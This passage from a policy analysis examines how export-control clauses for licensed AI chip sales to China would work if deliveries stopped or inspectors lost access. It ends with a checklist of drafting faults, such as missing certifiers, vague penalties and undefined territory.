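Deliveries can stop without either government leaving the deal. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China and had no plans to ship more. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne, and Washington had not announced an end to the licences. Under Clause B, a buyer in that position would have to keep admitting inspectors to earn permission for sales that the seller wasn't making. The clause should therefore specify whether unused quota carries over to the next year. If it does, the monthly limit would still prevent a sudden surge in deliveries.

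### Inspectors lose access

If China shut the inspectors out before their first report, Clause A would still end in month 60. The United States would then not know how China had used the chips it already had, and unlimited sales would begin.

If the inspectors lost access in month 30, after reporting compliance, nothing in Clause A would require anyone to respond. If officials then took seven months to establish what had happened and write a new rule, another 350,000 chips would arrive, for a total of 950,000.

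Clause B works much better here. The inspectors have to record the refused visit, and the permission ends automatically 60 days later, after another 100,000 chips have arrived. If they failed to record it, the permission would still run out in month 36. BIS could avoid most of the extra 100,000 by pausing deliveries on the day of the refusal and resuming them once the inspectors were back. An honest owner who refused the visit because the site had flooded would lose a few weeks of shipments.

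The 60 days also need a clear starting point, because the two sides may disagree about whether inspectors have access, as Iran and the IAEA did in 2026. The count could start on the day inspectors send a written request for access to a named site.

### Warning signs in a draft clause

These faults are easier to correct before a clause becomes law:

- The draft sets a date but doesn't say whether the restriction lapses, continues or returns on that date.
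- The date applies to something other than the restriction, as the 30 months in the SAFE Chips Act do.
- The condition concerns conduct that nobody can certify, such as "no military use", or a document that the restricting government writes itself.
- The draft names no certifier, or names one with a stake in the answer. Under Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the exporter certifies that a sale won't reduce the supply of chips to American customers.
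- The certifier has no deadline, no guaranteed budget or no instructions for what to report when it can't get in.
- The restriction is supposed to return, but the draft repeals its text. When BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) listed the five parts of the regulations that it was suspending and the date on which the suspension would end, so exporters could see exactly what would come back.
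- An agency can loosen the limit by redefining how to measure it. The U.S. Senate text of the SAFE Chips Act prevents this by fixing the definition of TPP as it stood on the day before enactment.
- The limit applies to each chip but not to the total, or leaves out a type of product that buyers could use instead. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. The SAFE Chips Act exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, which might cover such cards.
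- The draft doesn't say whether "China" includes Hong Kong and Macau. The SAFE Chips Act names both.
- The penalty is too vague to deter anyone, like the unspecified "future export restrictions" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's remote-access rule.
- The draft doesn't say what happens to chips in transit or to licences that a buyer hasn't used.
- The restricting government can withdraw by doing nothing, and the other side's obligations continue.
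- The drafters can't say how many chips would arrive between the start of a breach and the last shipment, or what those chips could compute.
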